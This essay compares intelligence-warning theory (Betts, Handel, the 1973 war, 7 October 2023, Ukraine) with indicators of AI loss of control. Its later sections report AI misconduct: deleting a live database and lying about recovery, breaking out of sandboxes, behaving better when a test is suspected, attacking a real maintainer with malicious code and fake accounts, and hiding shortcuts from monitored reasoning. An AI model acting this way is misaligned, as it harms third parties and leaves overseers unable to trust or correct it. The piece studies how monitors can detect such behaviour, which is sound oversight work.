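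Outside such periods, she believes, intelligence warns too little. In her experience, analysts were so anxious not to seem excitable that officials sometimes failed to notice they were being warned, although newcomers to the field often told her that agencies raise needless alarms to protect themselves. When she asked a competent supervisor why the agencies had not called the invasion of Czechoslovakia probable, given all the evidence, he said they were afraid of being wrong. An analyst who predicts an attack that never comes has made an obvious mistake, but one who misses an attack can always say there was not enough evidence.

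An essay in The Cipher Brief by a former Defense Intelligence Agency officer describes the same imbalance among the people who receive warnings. An official who acts on a false warning faces visible personal consequences, while many people share the blame for ignoring a true one. The incentive both writers describe is real, although both are intelligence veterans whose accounts partly excuse their own profession. Governments could reduce it by judging each alarm on the evidence available when someone raised it. They would then accept some alarms that came to nothing and criticise others, such as the one over Romania.

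### Betts and Handel on the inevitability of surprise

Two scholars developed a pessimistic argument in the 1970s that centres on these costs. In *Analysis, War, and Decision*, Betts (1978) argues that agencies cannot prevent intelligence failures by changing how they organise their analysis and communication. The evidence will remain ambiguous, and reforms fade as people forget the disaster that prompted them. Betts also blames leaders more than analysts for the major failures, because leaders often dismiss correct estimates.

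Betts considers the usual remedies, including worst-case analysis, competing advocates, a devil's advocate who argues against the prevailing view, and merging agencies. He concludes that they either demand more time than leaders have or create new problems while solving old ones. For example, worst-case analysis produces alarms like the one over Romania. Competing agencies give leaders more opinions to choose between, and merging them can produce a monopoly like Israel's in 1973.

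Handel was similarly pessimistic and summarised the difficulties in five paradoxes, but he recommended several of the remedies that Betts doubts, including separate intelligence agencies and devil's advocates. He thought they could soften the effects of a surprise but not guarantee against one. He also advised armies to plan on having no warning and to draw up detailed criteria for telling real alarms from false ones. His example criteria included the behaviour of foreign advisers and simultaneous mobilisation in more than one enemy country, both of which Israel had seen in October 1973.

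Marchio describes a failed American attempt to introduce a devil's advocate into intelligence analysis after the same war. William Colby, who had become director of central intelligence a month before the war, wanted an automatic challenge to any consensus. His staff predicted that everyone would want a devil's advocate but quarrel over the details. In January 1974 they tried out an advocate at a meeting of China analysts, and in November they completed a proposal based on interviews with intelligence managers. Some managers objected that everybody would know the advocate was playing a role, which would push the advocate towards increasingly extreme positions. Another asked what policymakers should do with a second opinion that the analysts had no reason to think correct.

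The staff found that managers were most willing to accept the options least likely to have a real effect, and nobody set up a formal challenge system. Some of those interviewed accepted a narrower version, in which analysts would work out the opposite case only when a mistake would have very serious consequences. That seems a sensible compromise because it limits the extra work to the estimates where it could matter most.

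Later history gives Betts some support. Marchio writes in *Tackling Today's Intelligence Challenges* (2026) that many American reforms of the 1970s disappeared, and that the agencies had to rediscover them after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the Iraq War of 2003. In *Strategic Warning* (2003), Jack Davis concludes from the public record that before September 2001 officials received and believed a general warning of a major al-Qaeda attack, but did not take protective measures to match.

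Gat (2024) gives the most sweeping evidence for the pessimists in *Strategic Surprise*, where he writes that every attempt at strategic surprise in the twentieth century succeeded. But his count may miss attacks that were called off because the attacker saw that the defender was ready. Japan also tried and failed to achieve surprise at Midway, although Gat may exclude attacks in the middle of a war. Ikani makes a related criticism of the research as a whole, which concentrates on isolated failures and overlooks warnings that reduced the harm without preventing the crisis.

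Even if some surprises are inevitable, governments may be able to make them rarer or less harmful. Jack Davis argues that warning should aim to limit damage, because avoiding every surprise is an unrealistic standard. He compares a government to a homeowner who pays for lights, strong locks and an alarm without knowing when, or whether, a burglar will come. Wohlstetter similarly advises governments to plan responses to ambiguous signals in advance, and Handel advises them to plan for having no warning. The pessimists and their critics disagree more about how much governments can gain from better analysis than about how they should prepare.

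### Israel's reforms and 7 October 2023

After 1973 Israel adopted several of the remedies that Betts doubted. The government gave the Mossad and the foreign ministry a larger role in producing estimates, which ended Military Intelligence's monopoly. Military Intelligence also created a unit to argue against the directorate's conclusions, known as Ipcha Mistabra, an Aramaic phrase meaning roughly that the opposite is more likely. Shmuel Bar, a former senior Israeli intelligence officer, recalls in *Intelligence and the “Unknown Unknown”* (2025) that the agencies competed to challenge one another's assumptions. He suspects that much of this was a bid for the politicians' attention but thinks it improved the assessments. Under the devil's-advocate system, analysts started from a hypothesis, even a far-fetched one, and worked out which signs would show that it was coming true.

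On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the Islamist group that governed Gaza, attacked southern Israel. Its fighters and others who crossed the border killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. According to *Michael Handel, October 7, and the Theory of Surprise* in Military Strategy Magazine, about 4,000 attackers broke through the border in at least 30 places.

Israel had obtained Hamas's attack plan, which it called Jericho Wall, at least a year before October 7, 2023. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) reports that intelligence officials dismissed the plan as "aspirational". The Gaza Division's intelligence officer is thought to have firmly rejected the possibility that Hamas would carry it out, according to The Jerusalem Post's *High Court clears publication of identity of Gaza Division intelligence officer*. A captured plan is not strong evidence by itself, since armed groups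 write many plans they never use. To find out whether Hamas meant to use this one, analysts needed to check whether Hamas was training for it.

In July 2023 an Israeli analyst reported that Hamas exercises matched at least part of a Hamas attack plan. The warning reached the intelligence officers of the units on the border. On 19 September Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, circulated a document within the Gaza Division. The South China Morning Post, citing the Israeli broadcaster Kan, says the document described plans to attack bases and settlements and take up to 250 hostages. The version of the story on the news site Nordot says the worst case under consideration was a few dozen attackers entering at three points.

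Late that month or early in October, a non-commissioned officer in Unit 8200, whom reports call Sergeant "V", emailed the Gaza Division's intelligence officer and others. IDA, an American defence research institute, quotes V as writing in the email that the attack was "no longer a plan only on paper". A lieutenant-colonel responded to V's warnings with "It sounds imaginary to me". V and the analyst who wrote in July may be the same person, so the warnings may not be independent. But their evidence should have carried weight, because Hamas would have had much less reason to rehearse the plan's steps if the plan had been only an aspiration.

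The officers who dismissed the warnings mostly accepted that the plan and the training were real. According to Military Strategy Magazine, they doubted that Hamas could carry out the plan because they imagined its fighters having to get past an alert Israeli army. They were probably right that the plan would fail against such an army. But it relied on surprise, and dismissing it made surprise more likely. The units on the border were at half strength that morning because of the Sabbath and a Jewish holiday.

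James Wirtz, who makes this argument in the magazine, sees it as an example of what he calls Handel's risk paradox. An attack that looks too reckless to be likely meets less resistance, which makes it less risky for the attacker. The paradox explains why officers might dismiss a bold plan, but it doesn't help them identify which bold plans an attacker will carry out, and most plans that look too ambitious probably are. It is more useful as a reason to ask what each such plan could achieve if the defenders were unprepared.

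### The night before the attack

Several new indications appeared during the night of 6–7 October. One was that Hamas members in Gaza activated Israeli SIM cards. Israel Hayom (2024) reports that this brought the head of the Shin Bet, Israel's internal security service, to his headquarters for the whole night. But according to the army and the Shin Bet, Hamas had activated such cards before without attacking. The activations were therefore weaker evidence of an attack than they now appear.

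The army's inquiry, published in February 2025, covered five warning signs from that night, and Ynet's *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* reports that officers explained them away. At about three in the morning, the head of Southern Command received a reassuring message that the Nukhba, Hamas's commando force, had not disappeared (Ilnai 2024, *'The errors didn't begin on Oct. 7'*). He could reasonably expect commandos to leave their usual places before an attack. But Unit 8200 had concentrated for years on Hamas's senior leaders and did not actively track its lower-ranking commanders and fighters. If Israeli intelligence was unlikely to notice the commandos leaving, the report that they had not left was worth little as a negative indication.

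Officers therefore had to decide how to respond to signs that might mean an exercise, a small raid or nothing. Even the most alarming assessments that night described something far smaller than the attack that followed. A senior military official told Israel Hayom that if the army had known 5 per cent of Hamas's true intentions, "we would have scrambled everyone".

The army could have woken the soldiers on the border and put more aircraft on alert without being confident of an attack. These precautions would have taken much less effort than calling up the reserves, although visible ones might have shown Hamas that Israel had seen something. But nobody briefed the air force commander, and the head of Military Intelligence, who knew of the signs, did not take part in the night's assessment.

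### What the review unit achieved

Before the attack, the head of the Israeli military's devil's advocate unit warned four times in three weeks that Hamas could soon start a confrontation, according to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, which relies on a report by Channel 12. Two of the warnings were letters to all the senior decision-makers in the army and the government. The head of the unit could reach them directly, whereas in 1973 a superior kept Siman-Tov's dissenting view from reaching headquarters.

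These warnings may have failed partly because disagreement was the unit's purpose. If the unit challenges the reassuring view in more than half of all quiet months, its warning has a likelihood ratio below 2. Four warnings from the same officer, based on the same argument, are hardly stronger than one. Readers who know this will discount the unit, much as the American managers feared in 1974. A devil's advocate can avoid the problem by naming an observation that the official estimate cannot explain, or one that collectors could look for. Readers can then judge the evidence without considering how often the author disagrees.

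V's case shows a different weakness. The reforms gave a specialist unit access to senior leaders, but an ordinary analyst with detailed evidence still depended on officers who thought the warning fanciful. Gat's claim that all the elements of the 1973 surprise recurred describes V's experience well, but it leaves out the review unit's letters.

The army's inquiry also found that Hamas had come close to attacking on three earlier occasions and had put it off. These delays make the dissenters harder to judge. An analyst who had correctly warned of one of those plans would have seemed to raise a false alarm, and officers who dismissed the warning would have become more confident. As in May 1973, the absence of an attack would have seemed to support the reassuring estimate, even though Hamas had only postponed it.

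Explanations of the failure still differ. The usual accounts cite psychology and organisation, and Stein (2024) adds leaders' worldviews and political priorities. On that view, a better review unit would not have been enough, because intelligence officers do not set those priorities. The army is still examining its own part. According to The Yeshiva World's *Israeli Intelligence Flagged*, the army's chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, appointed a panel to find out why it had not acted on reports going back to 2018. Roni Numa, the retired general leading the inquiry into the Jericho Wall document, criticised the army's reliance on technology (Israel National News, *October 7th massacre*, 2026). He thought this reliance had replaced professional knowledge of language and culture, according to a Hebrew report of his remarks (ערוץ 7, *כך נולד הכשל המודיעיני*, 2026).

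His criticism may explain why so many officers misjudged Hamas, but it cannot explain why they rejected V, who had understood the material. Helm (2026) reports in *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?* that Israel had still not set up a state commission of inquiry by the third anniversary of the attack. Government critics told Helm that the delay makes it more likely that evidence will be lost and testimony confused. Until a commission is set up, much of the public account will come from journalists' sources and the army's investigations of itself.

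### Ukraine in 2022

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022 after a few months of public alarm, so this time the alarm was justified. Copple writes that American and British intelligence warned their governments three months ahead. France and Germany did not believe that the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, was serious about invading. The Americans shared a good deal of their intelligence with these allies, and anyone could see the Russian troops in commercial satellite images, so the disagreement was largely about what Putin intended.

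The sceptics had some reason for doubt. Russia had massed troops near Ukraine in the spring of 2021 and then withdrawn some of them without attacking. Some Europeans also remembered that American intelligence had been wrong about Iraq's weapons before the 2003 war. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, later said that French intelligence had thought conquering Ukraine would have a monstrous cost and that Russia had other options. The French were right about the cost but wrong to assume that it would deter Russia. The analysts who doubted that Moscow would invade Czechoslovakia had made the same mistake.

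Evidence from the last ten days should have helped to distinguish an invasion from a bluff. On 15 February Russia announced that some of its troops were returning to base, but American and NATO officials saw no withdrawal and said that more troops were arriving. According to Copple, Russia set up field hospitals near the border on 19 February. A bluffing government might set up hospitals to make its threat more convincing, but it has less reason to announce a withdrawal and then add troops, because the announcement makes the threat look weaker.

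The American warning correctly predicted the invasion, but many officials wrongly expected Kyiv to fall within days. Governments also did less in response to the warning than they might have. The Cipher Brief points out that they imposed the heaviest sanctions and greatly increased military aid only after Russia had attacked. Ikani distinguishes between how accurate a warning is, how well it is communicated, and how willing leaders are to act on it. The Americans did well on the first two and had mixed results on the third.

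Acting earlier would also have had drawbacks. Sanctions imposed in January could no longer have served as a threat, and many European voters would have paid higher energy prices to prevent a war that their own governments did not expect. The Americans instead published much of their intelligence, which had smaller drawbacks but risked exposing their sources. If Putin had then called off the invasion, the French and German sceptics would have seemed right, and the Americans could not have proved that their warning had changed his mind.

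## AI indicators that disagree

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) applies I&W methods from military intelligence to the possibility that people lose control of an AI system. All three work at the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank. They define loss of control as a hypothetical state in which a system departs so far from its authorised limits that its operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the results. They cite Patton's article on the National Indications Center and distinguish indicators from indications much as Grabo did.

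### A warning scale for loss of control

The IST report proposes seven indicators, all of them kinds of behaviour:

- scheming, which means covertly pursuing the wrong goals while appearing to follow the right ones
- manipulation, such as finding vulnerable users and exploiting them
- deception, by false statements or by leaving out important information
- self-preservation, which includes avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement
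- unauthorised resource acquisition, such as obtaining permissions, tools or data beyond the system's limits
- goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues a goal that gave good results in training but causes harm in new situations
- model and behaviour drift, a gradual loss of safe behaviour over repeated deployments

The indications then determine a warning level.

| Level | Evidence |
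|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications in research, testing or deployed systems |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Several research findings on the same indicator, or isolated incidents in deployed systems |
| 3, high | Consistent patterns across deployments, two or more indicators in the same system, or signs that are becoming more frequent or sophisticated |
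| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5, emergency | Control mechanisms have failed, corrective measures do not work, and there is harm on a large scale |

The level rises as evidence converges. A single laboratory finding stays at level 1, however alarming it is, but several findings on the same indicator can reach level 2 without any incident outside a laboratory. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on the current level, but they write that all seven indicators have appeared in experiments, academic research and deployed systems, which rules out levels 0 and 1 under their definitions.

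The right level is harder to determine. In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a live database during a freeze on changes. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data. The IST report classifies this as deception, self-preservation and scheming. The incident fits level 4 because it combined three indicators, involved concealment and caused measurable harm, but it also fits level 2 because it was an isolated incident in a deployed system.

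The three labels also describe much the same act, since lying about a mistake to avoid correction fits all three definitions. Counting them as converging evidence is like counting the tanks, convoys and radio traffic of one military exercise separately. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Verma says that the step from level 3 to level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the situation. The IST report's chart of levels marks a similar threshold, above which nobody can return a system to a safe state without destructive measures. People could restore the database, so the incident falls below level 4 on that test, even though it fits three kinds of evidence listed for that level.

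The scale has no rule for conflicts between laboratory and deployment evidence. It counts only bad signs, so a good test result never lowers the level. Incidents in use raise the level even if the model passed every test, while a model that fails tests but causes no known trouble in use stays at level 1 or 2. This is cautious, but it does not distinguish a deployment that people have watched closely from one that nobody has checked. In the second case, the lack of known trouble is missing information, not a negative indication. Tkeshelashvili says in the same interview that people often dismiss odd behaviour in deployed systems as "glitches". Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI systems can do.

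The IST report lists two kinds of conflict between testing and use as warning signs in themselves. Good behaviour in tests followed by different behaviour in use is listed under scheming, and inconsistent outputs between the two settings are listed under deception. These are more useful than disagreement in general because they are specific pairs of observations. But the differences can have innocent causes. For example, testers often switch off safeguards that deployed models have, and users bring tasks that testers never thought of. An analyst would need to compare the model's behaviour in both settings, on the same task and with the same safeguards, before counting the difference as deception.

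Some incidents in 2026 also fell between the two settings. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported four cases in which Claude reached real outside systems while taking a hacking test. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the test to the open internet. A second scan of 9.2 million transcripts found no other cases as serious. These were controlled tests, which suggests level 1, but they could affect outsiders just as an incident in a deployed system could. Classifying such cases by who could be harmed would make more sense than classifying them by the purpose of the run.

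### Fewer broken limits and more suspicion

In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2. The company tests its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what a model can reach. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the new model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for the earlier Mythos 5 and 3.3 per cent for another recent model, Claude Opus 5.5.

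The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, tested a pre-release version of the same model. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 per cent of cases in one test, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Test awareness is a model's recognition, stated or internal, that it may be undergoing an evaluation.

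Testers feared that the model would break its limits, but they have mostly not seen it do so. This negative indication conflicts with a positive one, which gives them reason to doubt that they would have seen violations. Anthropic's training may have taught the model to stay within its limits, or the model may do so mainly when it has identified a test.

The two percentages come from different tests, but combining them shows how much test awareness could matter. Suppose that Mythos 5.2 also suspected a test in 96 per cent of Anthropic's scenarios. If it broke limits in 1.6 per cent of those and in 39 per cent of the rest, the overall rate would be 3.1 per cent. The result could therefore have come from a model that had not improved at all when it did not suspect a test. The calculation does not make this explanation likely, and a model may consider that it is being tested without acting on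 it. Still, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research that found causal evidence that test awareness reduced covert behaviour in earlier models.

AISI found the same pattern across several generations of Claude. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with a specified target, and counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone unconnected with the challenge.

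| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
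| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |

The two zeros deserve different weight. Opus 5.5 mostly wrote that such an attack would be wrong or outside its task, while GPT-5.5 mostly wrote that it could not get one to work. A more capable model with the same inclinations might succeed, so GPT-5.5's result is weak evidence of how its successors would behave. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low because that model ran out of working memory in about three quarters of its runs.

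The newer Claude models attacked much less than Mythos 5, but they also raised the possibility that they were in an alignment evaluation much more often. Mythos 5 did so in only 2 per cent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they cannot confidently attribute the fall in attacks to better alignment. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether improved training or test awareness explains the fall.

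Suspicion can distort results in either direction, depending on what the model suspects. A model that thinks it is in a simulation may behave worse than it would in real use, because it has less reason to expect that anyone will be hurt, while one that suspects its conduct is being tested may behave better. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89 per cent of runs that the results it was receiving were fabricated, so its 32 per cent attack rate may overstate how often it would attack a real target. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model mentions a simulation. They note that OpenAI found such remarks in 0.76 per cent of its internal deployment traffic, where the work was real.

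Another AISI result measures something different from the 3.1 per cent, though the two seem to conflict. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, describes an experiment in which researchers told models to try to leave a simulated sandbox. In the least protected version, 45 per cent of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. The 45 per cent excludes the 64 per cent of runs in which the model refused. If the model made an attempt in all the remaining runs, it succeeded unnoticed in about 16 per cent of the total. AISI measured what the model could do when asked, while Anthropic measured what it did without being asked. A model can become more capable of breaking out and less inclined to do so, just as an army can grow stronger while its government becomes more peaceful.

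Testers could separate the two explanations for the 3.1 per cent by running the same scenarios in a form that Mythos 5.2 can't distinguish from ordinary work. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a set-up whose runs no tested model could reliably distinguish from real deployment data. In such runs, the rate should rise towards 39 per cent if test awareness explains the improvement, and stay near 3 per cent if training does. Fifty runs would probably be enough, since testers would expect about 20 broken limits in the first case and one or two in the second.

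Making the runs convincing is the hard part. Souly published in April, and a newer model may recognise a test that older ones missed. Checking whether a model suspects a test is also difficult, because it may not mention its suspicion. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the challenge was for, 45 per cent of its answers identified an alignment test. It had raised the idea unprompted in only 2 per cent of runs. The question may have prompted some of those answers, but testers should not take silence as proof that a model suspected nothing.

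### Fewer shortcuts in the written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers check this text for signs of misbehaviour, often with the help of another model. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a training run in which this indicator improved for the wrong reason. Google meant to penalise a model for taking shortcuts but applied the penalty to its written reasoning instead. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

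Here the sources disagree about whether something happened. Anyone who read only the model's reasoning would have concluded that the penalty was working. Google could know about the unmentioned shortcuts only because it had another way to find them, and it warns that the drop in open discussion of shortcuts did not mean the model was taking fewer.

The total number of shortcuts may have fallen or risen, depending on whether the percentages are shares of all shortcuts or of all runs. If they are shares of all shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts before the penalty, about 89 were open and 11 unmentioned, and afterwards there would be about 35 open and 20 unmentioned. The total would have dropped by nearly half while the unmentioned ones almost doubled. If they are shares of all runs, the total rose unless the model had openly discussed shortcuts in more than about 41 per cent of runs before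 the penalty. The penalty may therefore have discouraged some shortcuts, but in either case it made the remaining ones harder to detect.

The penalty also made it less reassuring when the model's reasoning mentioned no shortcut. Suppose that the first reading is right, that the model never mentions a shortcut it has not taken, and that there is a 20 per cent chance of a shortcut on a given task. If the reasoning mentioned no shortcut, the chance that the model had taken one would be about 3 per cent before the penalty and about 8 per cent after it. An overseer who kept using the old figure would underestimate the risk by more than half, just as the number of open admissions was falling.

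The training rewarded the model for reasoning that did not mention shortcuts, and one way to earn the reward was to stop mentioning them. This explains the omission without assuming that the model intended to deceive. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

To check whether a penalty has reduced shortcuts, developers can give the model the same tasks before and after training and count the shortcuts in two ways, once from its reasoning and once from the finished work alone. If both counts fall, the model has probably changed its behaviour, but if only the count from the reasoning falls, it has changed what it writes there. This test works only for shortcuts that leave traces in the finished work, so developers should also include some tasks where they know exactly what a shortcut would look like.

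Written reasoning may be losing value as an indicator even without such accidents. 凤凰网科技 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the previous best. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers asked them to, though they had difficulty sustaining this over tens of thousands of words. AISI gives no figures on how often that happens in ordinary use. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

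### What Mythos 5 said about harm and what it did

In July 2026 AISI asked several models to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that in 10 of 122 runs an agent acted against real people or organisations on the live internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs.

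AISI (2026) reports that in the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project unrelated to the test and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* adds that the maintainer refused the code and that AISI found no resulting harm. AISI has since searched about 40,000 earlier test transcripts for similar behaviour. It cautions that the test conditions do not reflect how customers use the model.

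During the run, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. This seemed to excuse its behavior, because if it believed this, it had made a factual mistake, and better information should have stopped it. Its words and its actions were different kinds of evidence, and they supported different conclusions about how dangerous the model was.

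Järviniemi and colleagues tested this explanation by replaying the incident. During long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. They took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code, removed misleading words such as "persona", and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test or that the internet was real. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while a simulator without internet access supplied the results of its actions. Separately, they asked it direct questions about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

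Telling Mythos 5 not to attack had a much greater effect than giving it evidence that a real person would be hurt. With about four statements giving such evidence, it began to answer more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, counting those in which it only prepared further steps. If it had attacked because it lacked information, it should have attacked less often as the statements accumulated. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25 runs.

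Mythos 5 was the worst case, but six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked even though they answered, when asked, that doing so would harm a real person. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 but little or none in the others. Opus 5.5 did not attack, though it also wrote more about the possibility of an alignment test.

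The models' arguments for treating the maintainer as simulated were often bad. Järviniemi and colleagues compiled 15 types of clearly invalid argument, and Mythos 5 used them more than any other model. In 90 per cent of its answers, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was part of the exercise. Human programmers use such assistants too, so the file has a likelihood ratio close to 1. In 12 per cent of answers, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the world was artificial, although the year really was 2026. It occasionally counted agreement between independent sources as evidence of a simulation, when agreement should count against one.

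Some of the arguments were circular. The model reasoned that a fair exercise must have a solution, that the attack was the only route left, and that the maintainer must therefore belong to the exercise. This assumes the attack was part of the exercise, which is the point in dispute. Israeli analysts' reasoning was similarly circular in October 1973, when they used the Concept to dismiss the evidence against it.

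All the invalid arguments the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which allowed the attack to go ahead. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suggest that training may have rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion lets them finish a task. Their evidence for this cause is indirect because they lacked details of how Anthropic trained the model. In 25 of the replays, they also asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after every turn, and it called the maintainer simulated more often as the task went on, although the available evidence did not support this. That pattern is easier to explain if the attack led the model to its conclusion than the other way round.

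The replay does not rule out a simpler explanation. A model that has spent much of its training in simulations may tend to see simulations everywhere, whether or not this helps with the task. Researchers could distinguish this tendency from motivated reasoning by giving the model a task that requires a human manager's approval and making the manager obviously simulated. A model with the general tendency would reject the approval, whereas a model engaged in motivated reasoning would argue badly that the manager was real.

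The replay was a simulation, so a model that recognised this might have behaved differently than it would with a real maintainer. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of their main results for this reason. Mythos 5 rarely voiced such suspicions in the larger set of challenges, and the original attack took place on the real internet, so this doubt gives little support to the idea that Mythos 5 attacked only because it lacked information. The experiments covered only hacking challenges and cannot show how often the model's words and actions differ in other work.

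### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

AI developers also watch for signs that AI is speeding up their own research, because faster progress leaves less time to test each model and prepare for the next. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this speed-up, which applies if the company either observes or expects it.

METR, an independent evaluator, examined Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review in November, METR judged that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. On 10 November Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met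 the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current models.

The August report was a standing estimate, and METR's findings were indications against it. Anthropic's later announcement narrowed the disagreement. Anthropic and METR now both accept that the threshold applies, but METR thinks AI has probably already caused most of a large speed-up, while Anthropic's wording avoids relying on anything current models have done.

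Anthropic's more cautious position has some merit. AI improves most easily at well-specified tasks, because developers can check the answers and train on them. Progress on these tasks could double while choosing research questions or interpreting unclear results sped up much less. More computing power or more staff could also have contributed. If these alone would have made progress 1.3 times as fast, AI help would have had to multiply the pace by about 1.5 to produce a doubling. If they would have made it 1.8 times as fast, AI help would account for a factor of only 1.1. METR's conclusion depends on such an estimate of what would have happened without AI.

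Outsiders can't easily check that estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. That may be a good reason, but readers have to choose between a company with an interest in the answer and an evaluator whose best evidence they can't see. METR saw the evidence, so its judgement should count for more than an outsider's guess. A second evaluator with the same access would provide a useful check.

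Anthropic could test the main disagreement more directly with an internal experiment. It could randomly allow its newest models on half of a set of comparable research projects and measure how long each project took to reach a result agreed in advance. If projects took about as long with the models as without them, the doubling would need another explanation. The experiment would be expensive, and faster projects would not necessarily mean faster progress overall, because researchers might still have to wait for computing power. METR could therefore compare periods in which computing power and staff grew at similar rates but the use of AI grew at different rates.

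A warning threshold that covers expected as well as observed speed-up is sensible, since a company that waited for proof might have little time left to act. But an expectation is harder to check than a measurement. By relying on an expectation, Anthropic can accept the threshold without saying whether its August report was wrong, which readers need to know to judge how far to trust its next report. If Anthropic published how large a speed-up it expects and by what date, METR could compare that forecast with what the next models achieve.

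## How far the military precedent applies to AI

The 25th anniversary of the attacks of 11 September 2001 prompted several Americans to compare recent AI incidents with the warnings that preceded those attacks. One was Jen Easterly, who led the US government's cybersecurity agency from 2021 to 2025, in a New York Times article that also ran in the Oman Observer as *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026). She proposed that technical leaders from AI companies meet intelligence officials every week to write down the most plausible dangerous scenarios, the evidence for and against each, and the gaps in what they know. One senior White House official would then decide what to do. Her proposal closely resembles the Watch Committee of the 1950s, with AI companies as members.

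The House Intelligence Committee (2026), in its review of the 9/11 Commission's report, quoted similar testimony from Benjamin Buchanan, a professor at Johns Hopkins University. He told the committee that the government had failed to connect scattered information before 2001, and that private companies hold the most important information about AI. The committee's own recommendation on AI is mostly about terrorists using it to build weapons, a more familiar problem because it involves a human enemy. Tkeshelashvili and her colleagues at IST go further by applying the warning method to the AI system itself.

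Lawson (2026) rejects the comparison in *The 9/11 Lesson for AI?*, arguing that officials in 2001 had imagined too many threats, not too few.

The argument from precedent has four premises:

1. People who monitor AI have to make the same kind of inference as warning analysts.
2. Past surprises came from mishandled evidence more than from missing evidence.
3. The remedies that warning specialists recommend improve matters.
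4. False alarms cost little enough to accept.

### Whether the inference is the same

Military warning analysts and people who monitor AI both judge from indirect signs whether something dangerous is happening, and most such signs have innocent causes. Prior odds and likelihood ratios work the same way for a model that breaks out of a sandbox as for a division that moves to a border. The two jobs differ in what analysts look for and where they get their numbers.

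Warning analysts are usually trying to find out about a decision. The US military definition quoted by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describes an indicator as information about "the intention or capability of an adversary". Sadat decided to attack in 1973, and Marwan was close enough to him to report it. But nobody decides that AI research will speed up by a certain amount, so there is no decision for a spy to report and no decision-maker to whom Grabo's five questions could apply. This makes trends easier to monitor in one respect, because a trend itself cannot deliberately mislead analysts.

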